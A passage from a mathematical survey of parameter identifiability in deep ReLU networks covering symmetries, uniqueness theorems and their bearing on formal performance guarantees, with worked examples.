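# Parameter identifiability and formal guarantees for deep ReLU networks

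## ReLU networks, their parameters and what a guarantee claims

A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates two operations. The first, an affine map, multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The second, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), applies the function max(0, t) to each entry, replacing negative entries with zero. The matrix entries (weights) and the added constants (biases) are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. The parameters determine the function that the network computes, but several settings may give the same function. If only one setting does, apart from some changes that never affect the function, the parameters are called identifiable.

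Mathematicians proved the first results of this kind in the 1990s, for networks with smooth functions instead of the ReLU. Interest has since grown for practical reasons, including the theft of commercial models through their public interfaces. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021) gave a more hopeful reason in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, which is that recoverable parameters also provide "foundations to obtain formal guarantees on the performances of the network". Whether they do depends on how one defines "identifiable" and "guarantee".

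### Layers, bends and linear regions

Write σ(t) for max(0, t), applied to each entry of a vector. Bona-Pellissier (2023), in *L'identifiabilité des réseaux de neurones profonds ReLU*, a doctoral thesis, writes layer l of a network as

h_l(x) = σ(W^l x + b^l),

where the matrix W^l has one row of weights for each neuron in the layer and the vector b^l holds one bias for each. The last layer leaves out σ. A network with L layers then computes

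f_θ = h_L ∘ … ∘ h_2 ∘ h_1,

and θ stands for all the weights and biases together. All layers between the input and the last one are hidden layers, and a network with more than one of them is deep. The count of parameters grows quickly. A network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and 10 outputs already has 79,510.

To see how a function can give away its parameters, it helps to start with a single hidden neuron:

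f(x) = aσ(wᵀx + b) + c.

For example, with two inputs and w = (1, 2), b = −4, a = 3 and c = 5, the network computes f(x) = 3·max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 4) + 5. On one side of the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4, the neuron is off and f is constantly 5. On the other side, f has slope 3 in x₁ and slope 6 in x₂.

Suppose an observer sees only the values of f. The line where f bends gives (w, b) up to a nonzero factor, because any equation for that line is a multiple of x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 = 0. The neuron must be off on the flat side, which determines the factor's sign. The height of the flat side is c, and the slopes on the other side give the product a·w = (3, 6). The observer still can't tell how that product is split between a and w, so one positive scale factor remains unknown.

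With more inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane, wᵀx + b = 0, and the same argument applies. Both a and w must be nonzero, since otherwise there is no bend. According to Bona-Pellissier, most work on identifying or recovering the parameters of ReLU networks relies on this one property.

In a larger network, every hidden neuron has its own boundary between on and off. Away from these boundaries, each neuron either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the network is locally a single affine map. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) defines a linear region as a maximal subset of the input space, with connected interior, on which the network is affine. There are finitely many such regions, since n hidden neurons allow at most 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. Sometimes two neighbouring patterns produce the same affine map. They then belong to the same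 region, and the boundary between them can't be detected from the function.

The boundary of a neuron in a deeper layer is usually a bent hyperplane. Suppose the first hidden layer computes σ(x₁) and σ(x₂), and a neuron in the second layer switches on when σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) − 1 becomes positive. Its boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative, and the slanted line x₁ − x₂ = 1 where x₂ is positive. The two pieces meet in a corner on the line x₂ = 0, where a first-layer neuron switches. Such corners therefore carry information about the earlier layers.

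### When the function determines the parameters

The positive number that the observer could not find is undetermined for every ReLU neuron, because σ(λt) = λσ(t) for any λ > 0. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ therefore leaves the function unchanged. With λ = 2, the example becomes w = (2, 4), b = −8, a = 1.5. At the input (4, 3), the old parameters give 3 × 6 + 5 = 23 and the new ones give 1.5 × 12 + 5 = 23. At (0, 1), the neuron outputs 0 under both, so both give 5. A negative λ would not work, because it would move the flat part to the wrong side.

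The other change that never affects the network's function is reordering neurons within a hidden layer, as long as each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights move with it. Rescaling and reordering are the trivial symmetries. Rescaling works only for the ReLU and a few related functions, and it gives every hidden neuron of a ReLU network a continuum of equivalent settings. A network built on the hyperbolic tangent has sign flips instead, which are finite in number. We write θ ~ θ′ when trivial symmetries turn θ into θ′.

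Bona-Pellissier then defines θ as identifiable if, for every θ′ of the same architecture, f_θ = f_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′. This is the global form. The local form requires this only for θ′ within some small distance of θ. The parameters θ are identifiable from a set Ω if, for every θ′ of the same architecture, f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for all x in Ω implies θ ~ θ′. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) combine the last two in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, where they study whether a finite sample determines the parameters at least locally.

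These distinctions matter because identifiability can fail in quite different ways, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues construct small examples of each. Consider three hidden neurons without biases, whose outputs the network simply adds up:

f(x) = σ(2x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂).

The three expressions inside σ sum to zero, and σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, so reversing the sign of all the incoming weights leaves f unchanged. At (1, 2), for instance, the original neurons output 4, 0 and 0, and the reversed ones output 0, 1 and 3, so the total is 4 in both cases. No trivial symmetry does this, so it is a hidden symmetry, and the parameters are not globally identifiable. They are still locally identifiable, because the reversed network is far away in parameter space and rescaling is the only small change of the weights that leaves f unchanged.

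A network with two hidden layers of one neuron each can compute σ(σ(x + a) − 1 − a), which equals σ(x − 1) for every a > 0. The second neuron outputs zero around x = −a, where the first one bends, so the bend does not affect the output. Since a can vary continuously without changing the function, even local identifiability fails.

A poor choice of Ω can also make a parameter impossible to identify. The function σ(x + a) − a, again with a > 0, has a bend at x = −a. But if Ω contains only inputs x ≥ 1, the neuron is always active, the output is always x, and nothing in the data depends on a.

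Despite such failures, identifiable parameters exist in nearly every architecture. Grillo and Montúfar proved that they exist whenever the input layer and every hidden layer have at least two neurons each.

### The claim of 2021

The abstract of *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, calls parameter recovery "a curse or a blessing". An attacker who recovers the parameters can mount better attacks on the network and perhaps extract sensitive training data. But recovery also lets a user interpret the features inside the network, and it provides foundations for formal guarantees. The sentence about guarantees is still in the journal version, published in *Machine Learning* in 2023.

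The body of the paper contains surprisingly little about guarantees. The introduction lists "efficiency guarantee" among the reasons for studying the problem and refers the reader to a later section, but that section's discussion of motivations covers only privacy, robustness and interpretability. Two passages come closer. The first is a remark that if two networks agree on Ω and meet the paper's conditions, they must agree on every input, which "can be useful to bound the generalization error", but the paper gives no such bound. The second is a corollary about training on data generated by another network of the same architecture. If both networks meet the conditions, the trained one can have zero expected error only if its parameters are equivalent to those of the network that generated the data.

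Bona-Pellissier discusses theoretical guarantees further in a short section of the thesis, where the benefits mostly concern training. If the data determine the parameters, the best fit is unique, so any two successful training runs reach the same parameters regardless of the optimiser or random seed. A user might well want this kind of reproducibility, but it is quite different from a statement about how often a network errs.

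### What a guarantee has to fix

Before proving anything about a network, one must specify the function the proof concerns, the inputs or the probability distribution over them, the property to be proved, and the arithmetic the network runs in.

It can be unclear which function a guarantee covers, because a single trained network may exist as a Python program, an exported graph and code on a graphics processor. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TorchLean* that one can prove a property of one of these objects while the deployed system executes another. Even a different padding convention is enough to make the two compute different functions.

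Arithmetic matters because computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Even the trivial symmetries are exact only in real arithmetic. Multiplying a weight of 1 by 10⁴⁰ and dividing the outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the function unchanged in real arithmetic, but single precision cannot store the new weight.

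Guarantees differ considerably in the property they claim, and the one-neuron network above can illustrate the differences. Let both inputs range over the interval from 0 to 2. The largest value of x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 is then 2, so f(x) ≤ 11 for every input in the square. This is a worst-case claim. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual general form: if x lies in a set D_in, then f(x) lies in a set D_out. The best-known instance is adversarial robustness, where D_in contains all inputs within a distance ε of some fixed input and the property is that the network assigns all of them to the same class. A worst-case claim must hold for every input in D_in and does not cover inputs outside it.

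If the inputs are instead drawn uniformly at random from the same square, the expected value of f is exactly 5.5. This is an average-performance claim, so it requires a distribution over inputs, whereas the worst-case claim required only a set of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the template E[score] ≥ b, meaning that the network's expected score is at least b over inputs and labels drawn from a stated distribution. If the score is accuracy, even b = 0.999 would allow the network to fail on every input of some rare but important kind.

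Both of these claims concern a single network with fixed weights, whereas much of learning theory concerns the training procedure. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, presents the field's classical question as how large a sample must be for training to approach the best predictor in a class. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) treats a learning algorithm as a function that maps a training sample to a predictor. In a typical theorem, the predictor's true error is below a quantity computable from the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of that sample. Because the probability is over samples, it is not the chance that a particular trained network is good.

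It matters whether the network was fixed before the data were drawn because, as Bona-Pellissier explains, the law of large numbers applies directly only if the parameters do not depend on the sample. If a finished classifier is tested on 10,000 fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99 per cent confidence that its true error exceeds the measured error by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is about 1.5 percentage points for δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000. If training used those same examples to pick the best of a million candidates, the bound has to cover all the candidates at once, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1,000,000/δ) and the margin doubles to about 3 points. Real networks have a continuum of candidates, so theorists have to replace the count with some measure of how rich the class of functions is. According to *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025), bounds from a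 held-out test set can be tight but use up data that could have gone into training, while bounds from the training set leave all the data available for training but are generally loose.

None of the claims in this list is about whether the parameters are unique. Uniqueness could still help prove them, since a proof can use facts that don't appear in its conclusion, but this requires an argument connecting uniqueness to the claim. The form of that argument depends on what each party knows.

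### Who knows the weights

A developer normally has the weights in a file, and an auditor may too. They then know θ and, at least in exact arithmetic, f_θ. Identifiability then concerns whether quite different parameters could have computed the same function. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues argue that interpreting a hidden layer makes more sense if no other layer could have done the same job. Bona-Pellissier also suggests using identifiability to check test data. If a list of test inputs does not determine θ, one could add inputs that would characterise the network better.

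A customer who pays for each query to a cloud service sees only inputs and outputs. The network's weights are hidden but may be recoverable. They are identifiable from the set of queries if the answers contain enough information to determine them. An attacker who has found parameters θ̃ that reproduce all the answers so far needs a sufficient condition for identifiability to know whether θ̃ is correct or more queries are needed. The provider would like to show that a necessary condition fails, and can often make it fail by limiting the number of queries. Even if the weights are identifiable, they may be very hard to recover. Real answers also contain rounding errors, so the attacker needs inverse stability, meaning that networks with nearly equal outputs have nearly equal parameters.

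In the remaining situation, the theorist has data but no trained network to recover, and assumes that an unknown "teacher" network produced the data. A "student" network trains on the teacher's outputs. If the teacher's parameters are identifiable from the training inputs, then a student of the same architecture that fits every example perfectly has recovered the teacher, up to trivial symmetries, and will agree with it on all other inputs. The corollary on zero error belongs here, and identifiability looks most like a performance guarantee in this situation of the three. But the assumptions are strong, because the labels must equal the teacher's outputs exactly, without noise, and the teacher must fit the student's architecture. The definition of identifiability takes the network's existence as given, so it provides no way to test these assumptions.

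## Theorems on which ReLU networks are determined by their function

By the mid-1990s, mathematicians had a good answer to which parameters are identifiable in networks that use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Sussmann (1992), in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map*, proved that the parameters of a network with one hidden layer are unique up to reordering neurons and flipping signs if no smaller network computes the same function. Flipping a neuron's sign means negating its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, which leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output*, proved a similar result for deep tanh networks under a few conditions that almost all parameters satisfy. Two networks that meet these conditions and compute the same function must also have the same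 architecture.

Uniqueness is harder to prove for ReLU networks because the ReLU consists of two straight pieces. The values of a tanh network on any small ball determine its values everywhere else, but this is not true of ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron's weights can be identified only from the points where it switches on or off, and later layers can remove the resulting bend from the output. Since σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, negating a neuron's weights and bias changes its output only by an affine function, which other neurons may be able to supply. A uniqueness theorem for ReLU networks therefore needs assumptions about where the bends are and whether they appear in the output.

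### Four conditions on a deep network

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues impose four conditions on every hidden layer and call them P. To state them, cut the network at layer l. Let Ω_{l−1} be the set of vectors that enter layer l as the input x ranges over Ω, so that Ω_0 is Ω itself. Let g_l be the function that the remaining layers compute from the output of layer l. One of their examples is the network

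f(x) = σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) − 1) + σ(2σ(x₂) − σ(x₁) + 2),

which has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. Here Ω is the whole plane.

The rank condition requires the rows of each weight matrix W^l to be linearly independent. A matrix with more rows than columns can't satisfy this, so no hidden layer may have more neurons than the layer before it. A network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons can satisfy the condition, but one with two inputs and three hidden neurons can't. If the widths allow it, a matrix with random entries satisfies the condition with probability one. In the example, the weight matrices of the two hidden layers, (1, 0; 0, 1) and (1, −1; −1, 2), satisfy it because both have determinant 1.

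Next, every neuron in layer l must switch at some point in the interior of Ω_{l−1}. Otherwise the neuron acts as an affine map, as in σ(x + a) − a on the inputs x ≥ 1, and has no bend that would reveal its bias. In the example, the first-layer neurons switch on the two axes. The second layer receives vectors from the positive quadrant, and its neurons switch at points inside that quadrant, such as (2, 1) and (4, 1). This condition forces Ω itself to have an interior, so no finite set of inputs can satisfy it.

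The later layers' output must also depend on neuron i's value wherever that neuron switches. The function g_l is piecewise affine, so on each piece D it has the form g_l(u) = V(D)u + c(D). If D contains a vector that layer l can output and whose i-th entry is zero, the condition requires column i of V(D) to be nonzero. The earlier network σ(σ(x + a) − 1 − a) violates this, but the two-input example satisfies it because the relevant slopes are all nonzero. Along the axis x₁ = 0, its output has slope −1 in the first neuron's value. Along x₂ = 0, its output has slope 2, then 1, then −1 in the second neuron's value as x₁ grows.

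The last condition, which concerns telling the layers apart, is that the bends created by later layers contain no complete hyperplane. A first-layer neuron bends the function along a whole hyperplane, whereas the boundaries of later neurons usually have corners. Formally, the union of the boundaries of the sets h_l⁻¹(D) must not contain H ∩ int(Ω_{l−1}) for any hyperplane H. The example satisfies this because its two second-layer boundaries are vertical where x₂ is negative (x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2) and slanted where x₂ is positive. Each has a corner on the axis x₂ = 0, so neither contains a complete line.

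One-dimensional inputs show what goes wrong without this condition. Let r be the ramp function, which is 0 for x ≤ 0, x between 0 and 1, and 1 for x ≥ 1. Two networks with one neuron per layer compute it:

r(x) = 1 − σ(1 − σ(x)) and r(x) = σ(1 − σ(1 − x)).

The first hidden neuron switches at x = 0 and the second at x = 1 in the left network, and these are reversed in the right network. On a line, a hyperplane is a single point, so every bend is a complete hyperplane and you can't tell from the function which layer produced it. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use this pair, shifted down by 1, as their counterexample. They point out that every network with one neuron per layer and more than one hidden layer has the same problem.

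### The proof, one layer at a time

They prove that if two networks with the same widths both satisfy the four conditions on Ω and have the same output at every point of Ω, then the networks have the same parameters up to trivial symmetries.

The proof first rescales every hidden neuron so that its incoming weight vector has length 1. It then considers the set of points in Ω where f bends. This set includes the hyperplane of every first-layer neuron, because each of these neurons switches inside Ω and its switching affects the output. Later layers contribute no complete hyperplane, so the complete hyperplanes in the set are exactly those of the first layer. Since both networks compute the same f, their first layers have the same hyperplanes. Each hyperplane determines its neuron's weights and bias up to a common sign, because the weight vector has length 1.

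The rank condition determines the sign. Because the rows are linearly independent, each neuron has a direction in which its own input changes while the inputs of the other neurons in the layer stay constant. As x moves in this direction on the side of the neuron's hyperplane where the neuron is off, the later layers' inputs don't change, so f is constant. On the other side, f has a nonzero slope. The side where f is constant is therefore the off side, as in a network with a single neuron.

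The first layers of the two networks now agree up to the order of their neurons. If we remove them, the remaining layers compute the same function on Ω_1 and still satisfy the conditions. Repeating the argument leaves only the output layer, an affine map determined by its values on any set with nonempty interior.

### Flipping every sign

The rank condition may look like a technicality of the proof, but uniqueness can fail without it. The counterexample is the earlier three-neuron network, whose incoming weights are the rows (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1):

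f(x) = σ(2x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂).

All three lines where a neuron switches are visible in f, but the proof fails at the step that determines the sign, because x cannot move in a direction that changes only one neuron's pre-activation. That direction would have to be perpendicular to the weight vectors of the other two neurons. Those vectors are independent, so in the plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

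The signs really are ambiguous here, because the three neurons' inputs add up to zero and negating all the rows therefore leaves f unchanged. The same reasoning applies to any network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_jᵀx + b_j) + c,

in which every neuron has its own hyperplane and nonzero weights. The function determines the hyperplanes and how sharply f bends at each of them, so only signs can remain open. Flipping the neurons in a set J subtracts Σ a_j(w_jᵀx + b_j), summed over J, from f. The output bias c can absorb the constant part. The flip is therefore a hidden symmetry exactly when the vectors a_j w_j for j in J add up to zero.

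A small change to the weights can remove such a coincidence. If we replace the weight 2 in the counterexample by 2.1, no subset of the three rows adds up to zero any more, and the network becomes identifiable. It still violates the rank condition, because it has three neurons on two inputs. The conditions P are therefore sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

Networks in which several neurons share a hyperplane have further symmetries, because weight can be shifted between those neurons without changing the function. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, April 2026) classifies the symmetries of networks with one hidden layer. According to Grillo and Montúfar, this paper and *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, 2020) characterise all the symmetries of such networks, including those beyond reordering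 and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar also credit Ramakrishnan with an example showing that the signs of neurons in a deep network's last hidden layer can remain undetermined even if every bend is visible and the boundaries of neighbouring layers cross as they should.

### Unique compared with which other parameters?

The theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues requires both networks to satisfy P, so it does not rule out that a θ satisfying P computes the same function as some θ′ that violates P. An attacker can check whether a candidate θ̃ satisfies P, but cannot check this for the hidden network.

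Grillo and Montúfar show that earlier results establish uniqueness within different sets of parameters. Parameters may be unique among all parameters of the architecture, which is identifiability in the strict sense, among generic parameters, meaning those outside a negligible set of exceptional cases, or only among those that satisfy certain geometric conditions. The last claim is the weakest, and it is the one that the theorem on P supports.

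Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved the middle version. For architectures whose widths never increase, they found an open set of parameters that are unique among generic ones, even if one knows the function only on a bounded open region. Their networks are "transparent", meaning that at every input each layer has at least one active neuron. Their assumptions imply the first three conditions of P. Their additional assumptions about how later boundaries fold over earlier ones neither imply the fourth condition nor follow from it.

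Rolnick and Kording (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, allow widths to increase, and their method also recovers the architecture. But it requires knowing the function on the whole input space, and the boundary of each neuron must cross the boundaries of all neurons in the neighbouring layers. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues consider this a strong assumption. Grillo and Montúfar add that the argument proves uniqueness only among parameters that satisfy the same assumptions, and that it does not determine the signs in the last hidden layer.

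The two-layer example above satisfies P, but neither Rolnick and Kording's theorem nor Phuong and Lampert's applies to it. Rolnick and Kording's does not apply because the second-layer boundaries lie entirely where x₁ ≥ 1 and so never meet the line x₁ = 0. Phuong and Lampert's requires folds over at least two different earlier boundaries, and both second-layer boundaries fold only over the line x₂ = 0.

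None of this guarantees that networks with so many crossings exist in a given architecture. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) constructs open sets of such networks for architectures in which every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar found a likely gap in the construction. The construction forces the boundaries to cross, but every neuron in a later layer may be inactive near a crossing. The function is then constant there, so the crossing cannot be detected from the output and cannot be used in the reconstruction argument.

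### Identifiable parameters in almost every architecture

In May 2026, Grillo and Montúfar proved a theorem that removes most of these restrictions. If the input layer and every hidden layer have at least two neurons, the parameter space contains a nonempty open set in which every θ is identifiable among all parameters of the architecture. The widths may otherwise increase or decrease freely from layer to layer. Because the set is open, any small enough change to such a θ gives parameters that are also identifiable.

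Much of the proof consists of determining, from the function alone, which layer a bend came from. For generic parameters, this can be determined from where neurons' boundaries cross. If two neurons are in the same layer, both boundaries continue straight through the crossing. If they are in different layers, the earlier neuron's boundary continues straight and the later neuron's has a corner. Sometimes a later layer is off on one side and hides one of the four pieces that meet at the crossing, but the remaining three still show which neuron came first. Grillo and Montúfar collect these relations in a graph with an arrow from the earlier neuron to the later one. Any generic network that computes the same function must place its neurons in an order that respects the arrows.

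The restriction to generic parameters matters here, as one of their examples shows. The function

f(x) = min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂))

bends along three rays that start at the point (1, 0). One network computes it as

−σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) − 1) + σ(σ(x₁) − 2σ(x₂) − 1),

and in this network the ray along x₂ = 0 comes from the first layer. Another computes it as

−σ(σ(x₂ + 1) − σ(2x₂ − x₁ + 1) − 1),

where the first-layer ray is the one along x₁ = 2x₂ + 1. Both give −0.5 at (3, 0.5), and they agree everywhere else. A third network assigns the remaining ray to the first layer. The function alone therefore can't reveal which ray came from the first layer. The network whose first-layer ray lies along x₁ = 2x₂ + 1 is generic. In each of the other two, the second-layer neurons cancel exactly on part of the plane, and restricting the comparison to generic parameters rules out such coincidences.

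For generic parameters, the graph gives a much stronger uniqueness result. Suppose that every bend is visible on some polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, and that each neuron's boundary has a connected piece there that crosses the corresponding pieces of all neurons in the neighbouring layers. Rolnick and Kording's argument then determines everything except the signs in the last hidden layer. The graph depends only on the function, so any other generic network with the same function must also satisfy these assumptions, and the argument applies to it too.

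The signs are the deep counterpart of the three-neuron example. Flipping a set J of neurons in the last of L hidden layers preserves the function only if the matrix product

W^{L+1} D_J W^L D_{S_{L−1}} ⋯ D_{S_1} W^1

vanishes on the relevant regions. Here D_J keeps the neurons in J and deletes the rest, and the other D matrices keep the neurons that are active in each earlier layer. Grillo and Montúfar's definition of "generic" includes the requirement that all such products have the largest possible rank, which rules out a zero product. In the three-neuron network the product is just the sum of the rows, and its rank is 0 instead of 1.

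It remains to show that networks with all the required crossings exist. Grillo and Montúfar build them one layer at a time. The first layer's hyperplanes are nearly parallel and don't meet inside a chosen polytope, so they cut it into slabs. The signs are chosen so that at least one neuron is always active. Grillo and Montúfar then pick one point on each hyperplane and choose second-layer boundaries that pass close to the images of all these points. In the input space, every second-layer boundary therefore crosses every first-layer boundary. The construction continues inside a smaller polytope on which the layers built so far compute an affine function. The requirements all still hold after a small perturbation of the weights, so the construction yields an open set of parameters.

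A dimension count shows that an open set of parameters remains after discarding those whose functions some non-generic network also computes. Non-generic networks form a set of lower dimension in parameter space, so the functions they compute also form a set of lower dimension.

In the title *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, "most" refers to architectures. The theorem does not establish what fraction of the parameter settings in an architecture are identifiable, and its construction uses very orderly networks that trained ones need not resemble. Unidentifiable parameters also fill open sets. For example, a neuron in the second hidden layer with negative weights and a negative bias is always off, whatever their exact values. Identifiable and unidentifiable parameters therefore both have positive probability under Gaussian random initialization. Grillo and Montúfar list the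 volume of the identifiable set first among their open questions.

The question is also open for networks that have a layer with a single neuron. Everything after such a layer depends on one number, so the boundaries of later neurons can't cross, and it becomes unclear which neuron caused which bend, as with the two networks for the ramp. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with a one-neuron layer have no identifiable parameters, though they call this somewhat speculative. They also conjecture that every architecture has parameters for which only finitely many others give the same function, up to trivial symmetries.

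In the constructed networks, the graph contains a chain of arrows through all L hidden layers. A shallower network has too few layers for this chain, so no shallower network with generic parameters computes the same function, however wide it is.

### Minimal networks that keep hidden symmetries

Removing superfluous neurons, such as those that are always off, does not always make a ReLU network's parameters unique, although Sussmann's theorem suggests that it might. Identifiability implies minimality, meaning that no network with fewer neurons in some layers and more in none computes the same function. Grillo and Montúfar proved that the converse fails for ReLU networks. In every architecture with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer (including the output) and at least four in the last hidden layer, there is an open set of minimal parameters with continuous hidden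 symmetries.

The symmetries come from neurons that are always on. Let u₁ and u₂ be the outputs of a hidden layer, which are never negative, and suppose that two neurons in the next layer compute

p = σ(2u₁ + u₂ + 1) and q = σ(u₁ + 2u₂ + 1).

Both inputs are always positive, so the ReLU has no effect. Suppose the network sends p to its first output and q to its second. Now replace p by

p′ = σ(2.1u₁ + 1.2u₂ + 1.1),

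which equals p + 0.1q, and let the first output use p′ − 0.1q instead of p. The function stays the same, although the new weights are not a rescaling of the old ones. Anyone who tried to interpret p as a feature would be interpreting an arbitrary choice, since p′ does the same job.

In general, if W holds the incoming weights and biases of the two neurons and V their outgoing weights, one can replace W by MW and V by VM⁻¹ for any 2 × 2 matrix M close enough to the identity. Such matrices have four degrees of freedom. Rescaling the two neurons accounts for two of them, so two independent hidden symmetries remain.

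Both neurons are needed, because a single neuron can't transmit two independent quantities to the two outputs. Grillo and Montúfar prove minimality for the whole network by counting dimensions. The hidden symmetries remove two dimensions from the family of functions. Deleting a neuron removes as many dimensions as there are neurons in the two adjacent layers combined, which is at least three. Smaller networks therefore compute too few functions to cover the family, so almost all of its members are minimal.

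Always-on neurons violate the conditions P, which require every neuron to switch. But ordinary training does not prevent such neurons, and pruning a network to the smallest equivalent one would not remove the ambiguity they cause.

The same architecture can have both an open set of identifiable parameters and an open set of minimal parameters with hidden symmetries. According to Grillo and Montúfar, this differs from networks with polynomial activations, where if one generic parameter is identifiable, all generic parameters are. Determining whether a ReLU network is identifiable therefore requires examining its weights as well as its architecture.

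### A complete list of function-preserving changes

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) covers the case where a function does not determine a unique network. For networks of any architecture, it describes a set of elementary changes that together connect all the networks computing the same function.

Some changes affect only one hidden layer. Rescaling and reordering are of this kind, and so is replacing a neuron by several others, for instance through

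σ(2x) = σ(2x − 1) − σ(1 − 2x) + σ(−2x) + 1.

For tanh networks, Vlačić and Bölcskei had proved in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2021) that single-layer changes are sufficient. A short identity shows that this is false for the ReLU:

σ(1 − σ(1 − x)) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1).

Both sides equal the ramp r(x). At x = 3, for example, the left side is σ(1 − 0) = 1 and the right side is 3 − 2 = 1. The left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one. Since single-layer changes preserve the number of hidden layers, no sequence of them turns one network into the other.

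To describe the missing changes, Zhang and Bölcskei use Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. Its basic operations are

- negation, ¬x = 1 − x
- conjunction, x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- disjunction, x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y).

On the values 0 and 1 they reduce to the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". Each is also a tiny ReLU network, since x ⊙ y = σ(x + y − 1) and x ⊕ y = 1 − σ(1 − x − y). Logicians have a short list of axioms for these operations. Some are familiar, such as x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x, which corresponds to reordering neurons. A less obvious one is

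(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x,

where both sides equal the larger of x and y. As a change to a network, it rearranges several layers at once.

The proof relies on a completeness theorem that Chang established in the 1950s. If two formulas have the same truth value for every assignment of values to their variables, then finitely many applications of the axioms turn one into the other. Zhang and Bölcskei had to connect formulas with networks closely enough for this theorem to apply.

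They begin with integer weights and functions from the unit cube to the interval from 0 to 1. They first replace every ReLU neuron by ramps. If a neuron's input never exceeds 2, for example, then σ(t) = r(t) + r(t − 1). They then turn each ramp into a formula by removing one unit of weight at a time, using

r(t + x₁) = (r(t) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ r(t + 1),

together with r(t) = ¬r(1 − t) for negative weights. The ramp r(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), for instance, becomes x₁ ⊙ ¬(¬x₃ ⊕ x₂). Combining all the formulas into one long string would lose the architecture, so they keep each formula at its own node in a layered graph. A reverse procedure recovers the original network exactly.

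One of their examples shows how a logical axiom can link two architectures. On the interval from 0 to 1, the networks

σ(σ(4x − 3) + σ(2x − 1) − 1) and σ(3σ(2x − 1) − 2)

both compute max(6x − 5, 0). The first has two neurons in its first hidden layer and the second has one. Translated into logic, each becomes a conjunction of six copies of x, and the two formulas differ only in where the brackets are. The associative law x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z is enough to get from one to the other.

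The theorem states that two networks of this kind that satisfy a mild non-degeneracy condition compute the same function on the unit cube if and only if finitely many applications of the axioms transform one network's graph into the other's. Zhang and Bölcskei add axioms for division and for multiplication by scalars to cover rational and real weights, and they extend the result to any bounded box by rescaling the inputs.

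Whether a change counts as deep depends on the domain. On the unit interval, 1 − x is never negative, so the inner ReLU in the ramp identity has no effect and both sides equal x. Zhang and Bölcskei call such changes "pseudo-deep". The associative law and the axiom for the larger of two numbers are deep because they involve inner neurons that switch between active and inactive within the cube.

"Complete identification" in the title therefore refers to a complete set of rules for generating the alternative parameters, including all the hidden symmetries. This differs from identifiability, because the theorem does not show that any network's parameters are unique. The theorem also covers networks that violate P.

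In principle, the theorem yields a test of whether two networks are equivalent, but the test isn't practical. For two networks with integer weights, one could search through all possible derivations and, in parallel, compare the outputs at one rational input after another. If the functions are equal, the first search eventually finds a derivation. If they differ, they differ at some rational input because they are continuous, and the second search eventually finds it. But the theorem puts no bound on the length of a derivation, so we don't know how long the search could take. The formulas can also grow quickly, since every unit of weight removed from a neuron leaves two smaller formulas to work out. Even for ordinary Boolean formulas, the standard derivation passes through a normal form with up to 2ⁿ terms for n variables. The intermediate graphs also need not correspond to networks, so one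 can't in general follow the derivation as a series of small edits to a working model.

The rules are more useful for simplifying a network when a suitable derivation is easy to find. In one of Zhang and Bölcskei's examples, a network with two inputs computes x ⊙ y and adds a branch equal to σ(σ(y − x) + σ(x − y) − 1). The outputs of the two inner neurons sum to |x − y|, which is at most 1 on the unit square, so the branch outputs zero there. A few applications of the axioms prove this symbolically, and one can then delete the branch without changing the function on the square.

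## What a uniqueness theorem proves about performance

A uniqueness theorem concludes that two parameter settings θ and θ̃ are equivalent. Equivalent parameters compute the same function, so we can conclude that the two networks give the same outputs, but nothing more about those outputs. How useful this is as a performance guarantee for one network depends on what we know about the other.

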